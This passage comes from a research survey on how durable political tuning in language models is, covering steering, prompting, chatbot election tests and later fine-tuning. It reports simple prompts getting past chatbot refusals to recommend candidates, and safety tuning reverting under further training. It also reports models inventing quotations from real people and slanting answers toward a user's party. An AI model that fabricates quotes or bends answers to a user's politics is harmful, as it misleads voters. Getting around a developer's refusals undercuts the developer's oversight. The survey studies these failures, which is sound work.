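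The same style effect helps to explain why Instruct's average score of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), although Instruct's text was balanced. Tam attributes about two-thirds of the 0.169 to a constant inherited from the tweets used to train the autoencoder, and much of the rest to the formal style.

### Pushing on one feature and on the whole direction

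To test whether tuning had broken a causal link, Tam steered both models on 12 prompts, adding one feature at a time to layer 18 at strengths of up to 6 in either direction. The base model called federal diversity programmes a good idea without steering, but "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature at full strength. Under the same steering, Instruct described what the programmes aim to do. The progressive-advocacy feature made the base model call the programmes "a moral imperative", but only slightly changed the emphasis of Instruct's description.

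This result counts in favour of durability, since Instruct's neutrality survived a disturbance that made the base model partisan. Tam draws a more pessimistic conclusion, that tuning changed how the model generates text and left the partisan representation alone. One reason given is that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models. But that follows from arithmetic. If d is the feature and α the strength, then

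(h + αd) · ω = h · ω + α(d · ω),

and the added term is the same for any model. It carries no information about what tuning did to the representation.

Instruct's answers did become partisan under a different intervention. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered the model along the whole partisan direction, also at layer 18, on 150 prompts about contested issues. The additions were 15–30% of the activation's size. The model said Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when steered left, and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It attributed the second statement to a Republican congressman, but Tam could not trace it to him and found similar invented quotations from other real people.

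The effect extended to some questions that are not openly political. When asked for good places to move, the model recommended Austin and Portland under a leftward push, and Oklahoma City and Omaha under a rightward one. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no such pattern. The steering also did not always work as intended. Under a rightward push, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, citing medical associations.

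Both sets of results make sense if tuning increased the push needed to make the model produce partisan text. At strength 6, the whole direction moves the partisan score by 12.00, about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature does (1.46). The first set of experiments included the whole direction as a control condition, but Tam gives no sample text for it, so it is unclear whether Instruct stayed balanced. The second set can't settle this because it measured strength on a different scale. Still, Instruct produced partisan text under the larger pushes, so tuning did not completely remove the partisan direction's effect on the text.

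Tam also tried removing the partisan direction, which did not reliably make the text neutral. Instruct ordinarily continued "Medicare for All would" with a neutral description, but with the direction removed it continued with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests this may be because the lean is spread throughout the weights, partisanship occupies more than one direction, or later layers restore the signal.

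Another possibility is that the interventions may have disrupted Instruct's assistant behaviour in general, and its neutrality along with it. Instruct normally writes like an assistant, but many of the altered texts read like continuations of a news article, one of them with an invented byline. A difference in how Tam formatted the prompts could have had a similar effect. Pushing equally hard in random directions would help to separate a political effect from general disruption.

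### Evidence from other models

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, seem to have found a case in which a model's last layers override a political answer. They asked Mistral-7B whether taxing the rich to provide for the poor would have a positive or negative social impact, and steered layers 15 to 25. They then translated each layer's activations into the words the model would most likely produce from them. When they steered the model rightward, the middle layers favoured "negative", but the last two layers switched to "subject", the start of a reply such as "This is a subjective question".

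The override was one-sided. Without steering, the model favoured a positive answer, and leftward steering only strengthened that preference. Allowing only two answers may exaggerate this asymmetry, but the result suggests that a model's neutral reply can depend on the direction of steering. The override also did not always hold. When the researchers asked Mistral-7B about inherited wealth, rightward steering made its written answer supportive, though at a lower strength the answer still mentioned some concerns.

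*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* provides evidence that the partisan structure extends beyond English. The researchers steered 256 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's attention heads, a quarter of the total, and moved its Political Compass answers in either direction under 11 different wordings. The steering directions came from English text but also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

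Steering the Turkish answers in the liberal direction could also make many of them unusable. On a test with 62 statements, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 at one steering strength. In English, it never exceeded 1.4. Because the test forces a choice, the shift does not show that the model would abandon balance in an open-ended reply.

Other tuning methods may affect a model's internals differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined six kinds of preference tuning in three model families and found that they reorganized the models' activations in different ways. Two methods made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate inside the model. The preferences were not specifically political, but the variation makes it risky to assume that every neutral model resembles Llama 3.1 8B, which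 Meta tuned with DPO. Tam also notes the limits of studying a single model.

### When steering produces a refusal

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) give a competing account of the same Llama model in *Beyond the Surface*. They measure "ideological depth", which combines a model's ability to follow political instructions without failing and the richness of its internal political features. A model with great ideological depth is easy to steer in either direction, so depth in this sense doesn't indicate that a political orientation will last.

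The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Gemma 2 9B, a tuned model from Google, on 126 political statements. Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers as they steered it in that direction, and it almost never refused. The same steering mostly made Llama refuse more often. Llama's average refusal rate ranged from about 5.5% to 10.5%, depending on the steering method and whether the prompt contained an argument.

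Kabir and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to count the features the statements activated, and found 7.3 times as many per statement in Gemma as in Llama. When they switched off 71 of Gemma's most important political features, Gemma also began to refuse on most topics. They conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the features needed to argue from a conservative perspective, not because of a fixed safety rule.

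On this view, some refusals have no suppressed answer behind them to reconnect. But Tam's experiments suggest that this does not fully explain Llama's behaviour. The Instruct model wrote fluent conservative text when Tam steered it along the whole partisan direction, and the base model did so without steering.

The feature counts are also hard to compare. They include every feature that a political statement activated, whether or not the feature was political. The dictionary for Llama also came from the base model, so it may have missed features that matter in the Instruct model.

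Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that switching off features in Gemma may have removed some of its general ability, and in some cases the altered model failed to follow instructions. Later fine-tuning or heavy compression could conceivably do similar damage, so if a tuned model refuses more political questions afterwards, its neutrality has not necessarily become stronger.

### From partisan knowledge to fragility

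There is good evidence that Instruct contains a partisan direction, but this alone does little to show whether its tuning is shallow. Any model that can describe both parties accurately has to represent the difference between them. It must associate the right arguments with each side to set out the case for and against Medicare for All, and it must detect the slant in a paragraph to remove it. A model with no partisan structure would probably be worse at staying neutral.

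*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that steering along ideological directions transferred well to detecting political bias, but less well to simulated voting. Zhang infers that models encode political ideology in several partly separate structures, which fits Tam's difficulty in removing partisanship by deleting one direction. The structure a model uses to recognize partisan text may therefore not be the one that makes its answers partisan. A probe can find the first structure without showing how easily something could activate the second.

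Steering a model's activations strongly enough can make it produce partisan text, but this requires access to those activations. Prompting is a more ordinary method, and assigning a persona can be enough to shift a model's political answers. However, the model may return to balanced answers as soon as the persona is removed, in which case its tuning has not worn off.

The possibility of reconnection therefore does not by itself show that the tuning is fragile. Tam did not fine-tune Instruct on other data and retest it, and later training might strengthen, weaken or not affect the link between the partisan direction and the text. More direct evidence comes from attempts to recover suppressed knowledge from Chinese models and from research on elasticity, the tendency of a tuned model to move back towards its earlier behaviour under further training.

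Steering could also help researchers measure fragility if they recorded the smallest push that makes a model take sides. Suppose a neutral model starts to take sides when the push reaches 15% of the activation's size, but after fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, 5% is enough. Its ordinary answers might be as balanced as before, so its retention would be 1 even though the model had become more fragile.

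## Prompts that move a tuned model off its position

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can override political tuning without removing it. The retention formula also works for prompts. In the earlier example, political tuning moved a model from −0.40 to +0.20. Suppose a prompt tells both this model and its untuned copy to answer as socialists, and both score −0.80. Controlled retention is 0 with that prompt and 1 without it. The 0 is a fault only if the developer wanted the tuning to withstand prompts like this one.

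### Four kinds of pressure

For a model with a neutrality disposition, prompts can produce a partisan answer in four ways, and they don't all count against the tuning.

| Pressure | Example | Is a partisan answer a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The user openly asks for a partisan voice | A request for a speech against a carbon tax | Usually not, because the model is doing as asked |
| The context hints at the user's politics | A chatbot's memory that the user works for a trade union | Yes, if the answer leans the user's way without a request to do so |
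| The format leaves little room for balance | A 30-word limit | Only if a balanced answer would have fitted |
| Someone tries to defeat the tuning | A workaround for an app's refusal to recommend candidates | Yes, if the developer meant the refusal to hold |

The same words can belong in different rows, depending on what the developer wants the model to do. An order to name one candidate is an ordinary request if the developer allows the model to pick one, but if the developer trained it to decline, repeating or disguising the order is an attempt to defeat the tuning.

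The standard for failure also changes when a model has been tuned to favor one side. A campaign that tunes a chatbot to argue its case may want it to refuse to write for the other side, and would then count it as a failure if the chatbot complied when a user openly asked it to.

### Open requests for one side

Current models rarely refuse to argue a side. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and letters. Each combination had three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This made 148,302 requests across the six models.

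When the prompt called the proposal a bad idea, each of the six models argued against it in 97.0% to 99.3% of its texts, averaged across the proposals. When the prompt called it a good idea, they argued for it in 82.9% to 93.2%. Only 0.9% of all the texts were refusals. OpenAI's model was the most neutral of the six when the prompt was neutral, but it followed the negative prompts 98.0% of the time and the positive ones 83.3% of the time.

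Models respond less reliably to a political label alone than to a request to argue about a particular policy. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* used 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Seven open-weight models answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each of these people, then answered them again with "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" added to the description.

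The table shows how far each label moved the average score. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right on the economic axis and towards authoritarianism on the social axis.

| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
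| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes, usually further than the left-libertarian label did. This is probably partly because the models' answers without a label already fell mainly in the left-libertarian quarter, so matching the right-authoritarian label required a much larger change.

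Three of the four small models moved right economically when prompted with the left-libertarian label. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under that label than under the right-authoritarian one. This may be because "libertarian" often implies free-market views in American usage, and a small model may respond to that word more than to "left". A prompt can move a model a long way in a direction the user did not want.

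The experiment shows that a label easily shifts the common left-libertarian default, at least in the three largest of these seven models and on a forced-choice test. It can't show how well deliberate tuning resists a label, because nobody had given the models a political lean on purpose.

### Instructions compared with worked examples

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found much less movement when they gave models political instructions. They expanded a 20-question survey from 1996 into 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They measured how much a model's answers differed between a left-wing prompt and a right-wing one.

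The researchers tried three kinds of prompt:

- a system prompt that told the model to take a left or right position
- a system prompt that also spelled out positions on nine topics, including gun control and healthcare
- a user prompt with four example questions on those topics, already answered from the left or the right

The two kinds of system prompt had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. The main exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The answered examples caused substantial shifts, mostly on economic questions, and the shifts grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

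The researchers put instructions in the system prompt and political examples in the user prompt, so the results don't establish that models respond more to users than to system prompts. In the system-prompt experiments, the user prompt also included four answered questions on harmless subjects, such as whether people should take off their shoes indoors. Those examples came right before the test question and may have diluted the instruction. Putting the political examples in the system prompt would show whether the difference came from where the text was placed or from the use of examples instead of instructions.

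A further check casts doubt on some of the shifts. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models moved further than before but in the wrong direction. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models still shifted as expected. The researchers suspect that models may have seen similar questionnaires in training. The prompts may also have changed how readily the other models said "yes", regardless of the question. That would fit the final experiment, which mixed both versions of the questions so that a tendency to say "yes" would largely cancel out. Most models other than GPT-5 mini and nano then showed only limited shifts.

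Size alone doesn't explain which models adapted in tests by Bianchi and colleagues, who conclude that newer frontier models adapt reliably while small and older ones do not. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models, was among the most adaptable, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English even with nine examples. GPT-5 mini and nano moved on both axes in all six languages tested. A model's age or its developer's training methods may matter more than its size.

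Llama 3.3 70B is the most instructive case. The label "right-authoritarian" moved it by 5 to 7 points on the Political Compass, although its political answers were stable under a different kind of prompt in the other experiment. The two experiments also used different questions and scoring, but a claim that a model is "robust to prompting" still needs to specify which prompts were tested.

### Prompting a model that already has a lean

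Few studies combine deliberate political tuning with political prompts. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to five positions in US politics: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. The training material included politicians' public statements, party manifestos and bills from Congress. They trained each model with LoRA in two stages, first on a broad direction and then on a narrower position.

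The researchers compared three conditions: the original model with a prompt naming the position it should take, the fine-tuned model with no such prompt, and the fine-tuned model with a prompt naming the position it already had.

Fine-tuning separated the positions much more clearly than prompting did. On the Political Compass, the gap between the progressive-left and centre versions was 2.44 points with prompting alone and 7.38 with fine-tuning alone. On another questionnaire, scored from −100 to +100, the gap between the two most extreme positions was 4.2 points with prompting and 28.5 with fine-tuning.

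Adding the prompt to the fine-tuned models changed little. It sharpened some differences when the models ranked political statements, but it did not help the questionnaires distinguish neighbouring positions. When the models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, the results with and without the prompt did not differ significantly.

This doesn't show that the installed leanings were hard to shift, because the prompts only matched the leanings the models already had. If a conservative model's answers don't change when it is told to be conservative, there may have been nothing to change. To test durability, Paschalides and colleagues would have had to tell the conservative model to be progressive, with the original model as a control.

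The researchers started from base models rather than assistants, so the weak effect of prompting alone may not hold for ordinary chatbots. The training examples also included a system message describing the model as having a "strong and unwavering political ideology", without naming one. A model might therefore learn to express its lean most strongly when that message is present. Testing it with an ordinary customer-service prompt would show how much of the lean depends on the message.

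### Hints about the user's politics

Users often reveal something about their politics without asking for a political answer. The persona experiment gives some idea of what models associate with such details. When no political label was added, descriptions of people connected with history led to more left-wing economic answers than average, and descriptions of people in business led to more right-wing ones. The differences were largest on a few economic statements, including ones about regulating companies and selling drinking water. However, some of the descriptions contained explicit political cues. The models were also impersonating these people, and a model that favours regulation when playing a historian won't necessarily do so when answering one.

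Princeton researchers tested the more realistic situation just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same election questions through their own accounts. Each question ran twice with the chatbot's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. The repeats mattered because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Two language models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether it was personalized.

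With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized.

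This is a small failure of neutrality. The users had not asked for answers that suited their party, and someone who sees only one version of an answer cannot notice the difference. A standard test that sends questions without user history would not detect it either.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 167 people about a week after the election. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), the answers still differed when memory was on, but the shift towards the user's party was less certain (0.08 standard deviations, p = 0.07). ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. Personalization had no substantial effect on these recommendations.

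The increase doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI changed the model. The questions were now about whom the user should have voted for, and a rule against influencing an upcoming election may not cover a finished one. ChatGPT's sources had also changed. Before the election, it cited the voting-information service Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice, and afterwards it never did.

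Chatbots can recommend candidates much more often in longer conversations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* describes a Yale University study in which about 2,500 people used chatbots to learn about their Senate races. When users asked for a choice without sharing their views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

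Such a recommendation can be a reasonable service. A chatbot that names the candidate closest to a user's stated views works much like the online questionnaires many voters use to match their opinions to parties. It shows a political lean if its wrong matches favour one party more often than others. The Yale researchers did not measure the accuracy or slant of the recommendations, so the 79% figure shows only how willing ChatGPT was to recommend someone.

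A prompt that states only one priority leaves the chatbot more freedom. In January 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) sent five chatbots 1,220 queries in four languages, asking which Spanish party to vote for given a main concern such as housing. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity declined in over 90%. The Spanish Socialist Workers' Party was the most frequent recommendation in every language. A concern about housing doesn't determine which party has the best housing policy, so the chatbots had to supply that judgement from their training or their sources.

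### Three tests of chatbots in 2026

Three widely reported tests seem to disagree about the politics of current models. The *Washington Post* tested 30-word answers and found a strong left lean in OpenAI's model, while the Swedish study found OpenAI's model mostly neutral. Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, forced OpenAI's model to choose between midterm candidates and found that it nearly always chose Democrats. The tests differed in their models, questions and formats.

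For the *Post* test in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked each model more than two dozen political questions through its API, the interface developers use to build on a model. The system prompt set the word limit, asked for simple language and ruled out the first person. A reporter sorted the answers by hand into those with left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Repeating each question five times gave fairly stable results.

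Bruinsma and colleagues also used an API service but set no word limit in the prompt and allowed roughly 1,000 tokens per answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the texts, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its classifications against those of human coders. Convovo's test covered nearly 500 races for Congress and governor.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
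| Schaul, June | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Grok 4.3: only left-leaning arguments in 40% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July to August | GPT Chat Latest, May version: mostly neutral on 77 of 107 proposals | Grok 4.3: mostly neutral on 9 of 107 |
| Convovo, October | GPT-6.1 Sol: Democrats in 97% of answers | Grok 4.7: Republicans in 92% |

The word limit can't explain why the one-sided answers in the *Post* test usually leaned left, or why the models differed so much. Gemini 3.1 Pro fit both sides into 93% of its answers, so a one-sided answer from a model whose developer promises neutrality counts as a failure. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

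The gap between 80% one-sided answers and mostly neutral Swedish texts doesn't measure the effect of the word limit, because the OpenAI models, languages and tasks also differed. A cleaner test would be to ask the same model the same questions with limits of 30 and 300 words. The study on which the *Post* based its questions allowed longer answers but used older models.

In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argues for the euro is doing what the prompt suggests. Such wording may help explain why no model mostly argued against any of the 107 proposals under the neutral prompts. It also makes the balance of OpenAI's model more notable, because that model often added the other side when the wording favoured one.

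A tendency to agree with a proposal's wording doesn't explain Grok's results, however. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok was more conservative than the others on both proposals, even though the proposals point in opposite political directions. It was also more supportive of deporting people for minor offences and of banning burqas in public.

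The same version of Grok gave more left-only than right-only answers in the *Post* test. Both findings can be true because a model can lean left on many questions and right on a few, a pattern that an average over many topics would hide. According to The Decoder, Grok 4.3 took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the *Post* test, which matches its Swedish answers on gender.

Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a chatbot called Arya that it describes as built on conservative principles. In the *Post* test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. If Gab set Arya's politics with a system prompt, the newspaper's own instructions may have weakened or replaced it. If Gab instead trained conservative views into the weights, that training evidently did not carry over to short answers on these questions.

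All three tests used isolated prompts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) notes that ordinary users often have a conversation history, which the team plans to study next.

### When search supplies the lean

Convovo's prompt forbade a balanced answer, so choosing a candidate was not in itself a failure. The consistency of the choices still needs an explanation, because a model with no lean could have followed the prompt by picking Democrats in some races and Republicans in others.

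Web search accounts for at least part of the result. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Parikh retested 30 races with search switched off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT chose a Democrat in 24 races, a Republican in one and nobody in five. Grok no longer leaned Republican. It declined to choose in 27 races, despite the instruction not to hedge, and picked Democrats in the other three.

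Parikh concludes that GPT's preference comes from its weights and Grok's from its search terms and sources. With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion.

A lean in Grok's weights could still affect what it searches for, even if the lean doesn't show when search is off. Hidden instructions could do the same. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every API request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Without knowing what those tokens contained, an outsider can't separate the effects of Grok's training from those of its instructions.

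If Grok is connected to a company's own documents instead of the web, it might lose its Republican lean even though its weights stay the same, but GPT's preference for Democrats would probably remain after the same change.

### Getting around a refusal

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend a candidate when Convovo asked them the same direct question. OpenAI based its objection to the test on this refusal. The apps may use different system prompts, extra filters or differently trained models. Whatever the cause, developers who use the API don't automatically get the same refusal.

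Parikh also found that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards, and that the resulting recommendations largely matched those from the API. Of the three chatbot tests, this is the clearest case of tuning failing to hold, because the apps had already declined the request. The recommendations were not a random mixture of Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that there was a consistent preference behind the refusals.

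Such a failure is more serious the less effort it takes to cause. Safeguards that fail when a question is casually reworded will fail for ordinary users, but ones that only a specialist can defeat after many attempts may still be useful. The Princeton figures give some sense of ordinary use, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate before the election when people plainly asked for advice. A near-zero failure rate on ordinary questions doesn't rule out a high rate under deliberate attack.

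Researchers also use prompts to draw out what Chinese models withhold on political topics. One successful attempt is weak evidence of how well the training usually holds in these models, too. If an untuned copy withstands as many attempts as the tuned model, the political tuning adds no protection against a determined user, even if the model's everyday answers are balanced.

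## What later fine-tuning does to a political orientation

Later fine-tuning can permanently remove a political orientation, whereas a prompt cannot. Few researchers have deliberately given a model a political orientation and then trained it on something else. However, several experiments have further trained released assistants such as GPT-4.1, which already have a default stance, and then measured their politics again. These experiments show how well a default stance survives, which is indirect evidence about one installed deliberately.

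Researchers have observed drift and replacement in these experiments. Relapse has a proposed mechanism, but almost no political evidence.

### Elasticity, a proposed mechanism for relapse

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that language models are elastic, meaning that a tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone fine-tunes it further. They treat a model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits a dataset. Because a model's capacity is limited, it compresses most efficiently overall by favouring the largest dataset.

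The main theorem concerns three datasets: a huge one for pretraining, a much smaller one for tuning, and an even smaller one that arrives later. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the first two gets worse, but it worsens much faster for the smaller of them. In simplified form,

size of a dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

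Rozado trained RightWingGPT on 6.8 million tokens, whereas even a small model may be pretrained on 3 trillion, about 440,000 times as many. Taken literally, the formula implies that later training would damage such a model's fit to the political text about 440,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

That figure is not a realistic forecast. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning comes last and does not return to the older data, so recent examples probably have much more influence than they would in proportion to their number. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. It would take an experiment to establish that the model's old answers come back, because a poorer fit to the tuning data does not by itself mean that they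 do.

### What the elasticity experiments tested

Ji and colleagues first tested whether fine-tuning is easier to undo than to apply. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers, and saved a copy of each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones.

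Training a later copy of a model on an earlier copy's answers produced a lower training loss, or prediction error, than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last copy learned from the first and 0.235 when the first learned from the last. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different text, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

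A second experiment tested something closer to relapse. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. The models with the most positive training scored best at first, but they deteriorated fastest under the negative training and ended up scoring worse than models with less positive training. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

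This rebound grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

If political tuning behaved the same way, adding more political examples would be a poor way to make a leaning last. But Ji and colleagues did not test politics, and their later training always opposed the earlier training. The political equivalent would be training a right-leaning model on left-leaning answers, which is quite different from a company fine-tuning a model on customer-service conversations.

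The content of the later data may matter a lot. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity theory and argues that examples trigger the most reversion when their target answers differ greatly from what the tuned model would have written. Customer-service replies that resemble the model's own style might therefore cause less reversion than blunt or opinionated ones, although this work also concerns safety rather than politics.

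It is also unclear what political orientation a model would have if later fine-tuning undid its political tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B took sides in Tam's experiments, but not always the same side. A right-tuned model that returned to this behaviour would become inconsistent, and would not necessarily acquire the left lean common among assistants. If that lean comes from the developer's own tuning, elasticity predicts that it is also vulnerable to later fine-tuning.

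### Economics answers that change a model's views on crime

The clearest evidence of drift comes from Graham and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on economics and tested it on other subjects. They used 200 questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, all in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital income and wealth. Both positions are defensible, and the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

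A GPT-4.1 judge scored the models' answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The researchers then calculated two things:

- **Breadth** is the range of untrained topics on which the fine-tuned model's average score differs significantly from the original model's.
- **Amplification** is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than a prompt containing five of the same training examples.

Both the right-leaning and the left-leaning economics data significantly shifted the model's answers on all ten other subjects, including health, education and history before 1900. They also shifted its answers on everyday matters such as food and holidays. Its answers to control questions about jigsaw puzzles and similar hobbies barely changed.

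Amplification depended on the direction of the training. In the table, negative numbers are shifts to the right and positive ones are shifts to the left.

| Topic | Right-leaning data: fine-tuned | Right-leaning data: prompt only | Left-leaning data: fine-tuned | Left-leaning data: prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
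| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Graham and colleagues suggest using such prompts as an easy way to predict what fine-tuning will do. This works fairly well for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it would have missed the shift on criminal justice and predicted a slight move in the opposite direction.

Fine-tuning also made the model more likely to give extreme answers. The researchers asked it about eight groups or topics, with questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?" The original model never gave an extreme answer, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did so 28% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the same training answers in a typical chatbot style, the rate fell to 2%.

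Because GPT-4.1 was both the model under test and the judge, the researchers also compared the model's answers to 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original model's answers were closer to Democrats' by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Training on 200 right-leaning economics examples cut this gap to 0.008, and left-leaning data widened it to 0.072.

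Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by up to 0.11 on criminal justice. This may be because a model that starts on the left moves right as it becomes more balanced, so the shift need not mean that the answers carried a right-wing message. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the model started at 0.582, slightly left of the midpoint, and balanced training brought it down to 0.521.

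Training Gemma on balanced answers shifted the judge's score further right (by 0.060) than training it on right-leaning answers did (0.039). A test without a judge gave the more intuitive result, with right-leaning training having the larger effect. When Gemma had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, it chose the left one 38.6% of the time before either training, 32.1% after balanced training and 20.7% after right-leaning training.

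At least two mechanisms could explain why training on one subject spreads to others. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for an explanation in the model's neurons. The researchers fine-tuned four models on six political topics, looked for the neurons whose activity changed most, and distinguished those tied to one topic from "general political neurons". If the same neurons affect answers about both taxes and policing, training on taxes could change both. Both explanations could be true, since a model might use shared neurons to represent a type of person.

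### Human resources and finance data

Few companies would train a customer-facing model on essays about tax policy, so Graham and colleagues also tried smaller datasets that a business might use. The table shows the average shift across the ten untrained subjects.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
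| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict moved it almost as far left as fine-tuning it on 200 left-leaning answers about economics. The workplace dataset has a slant, but a human resources department could easily approve it without thinking of it as political. For example, when a manager asks why women leave the company at higher rates, the training answer attributes this to a systemic problem and recommends a pay audit.

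Fine-tuning on balanced business and finance advice had almost no effect, shifting the model by no more than 0.03 on any subject, so the slant of the text mattered here. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found instead that neutral text moved scores about as often as political text did, but it used smaller models and a forced-choice test.

The researchers also tried to contain the drift by mixing the economics data with an equal number of generic examples about programming, productivity and similar topics. This roughly halved the leftward shift, which remained significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift almost disappeared, averaging −0.02 and reaching significance on only two subjects. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which right-leaning training has to overcome.

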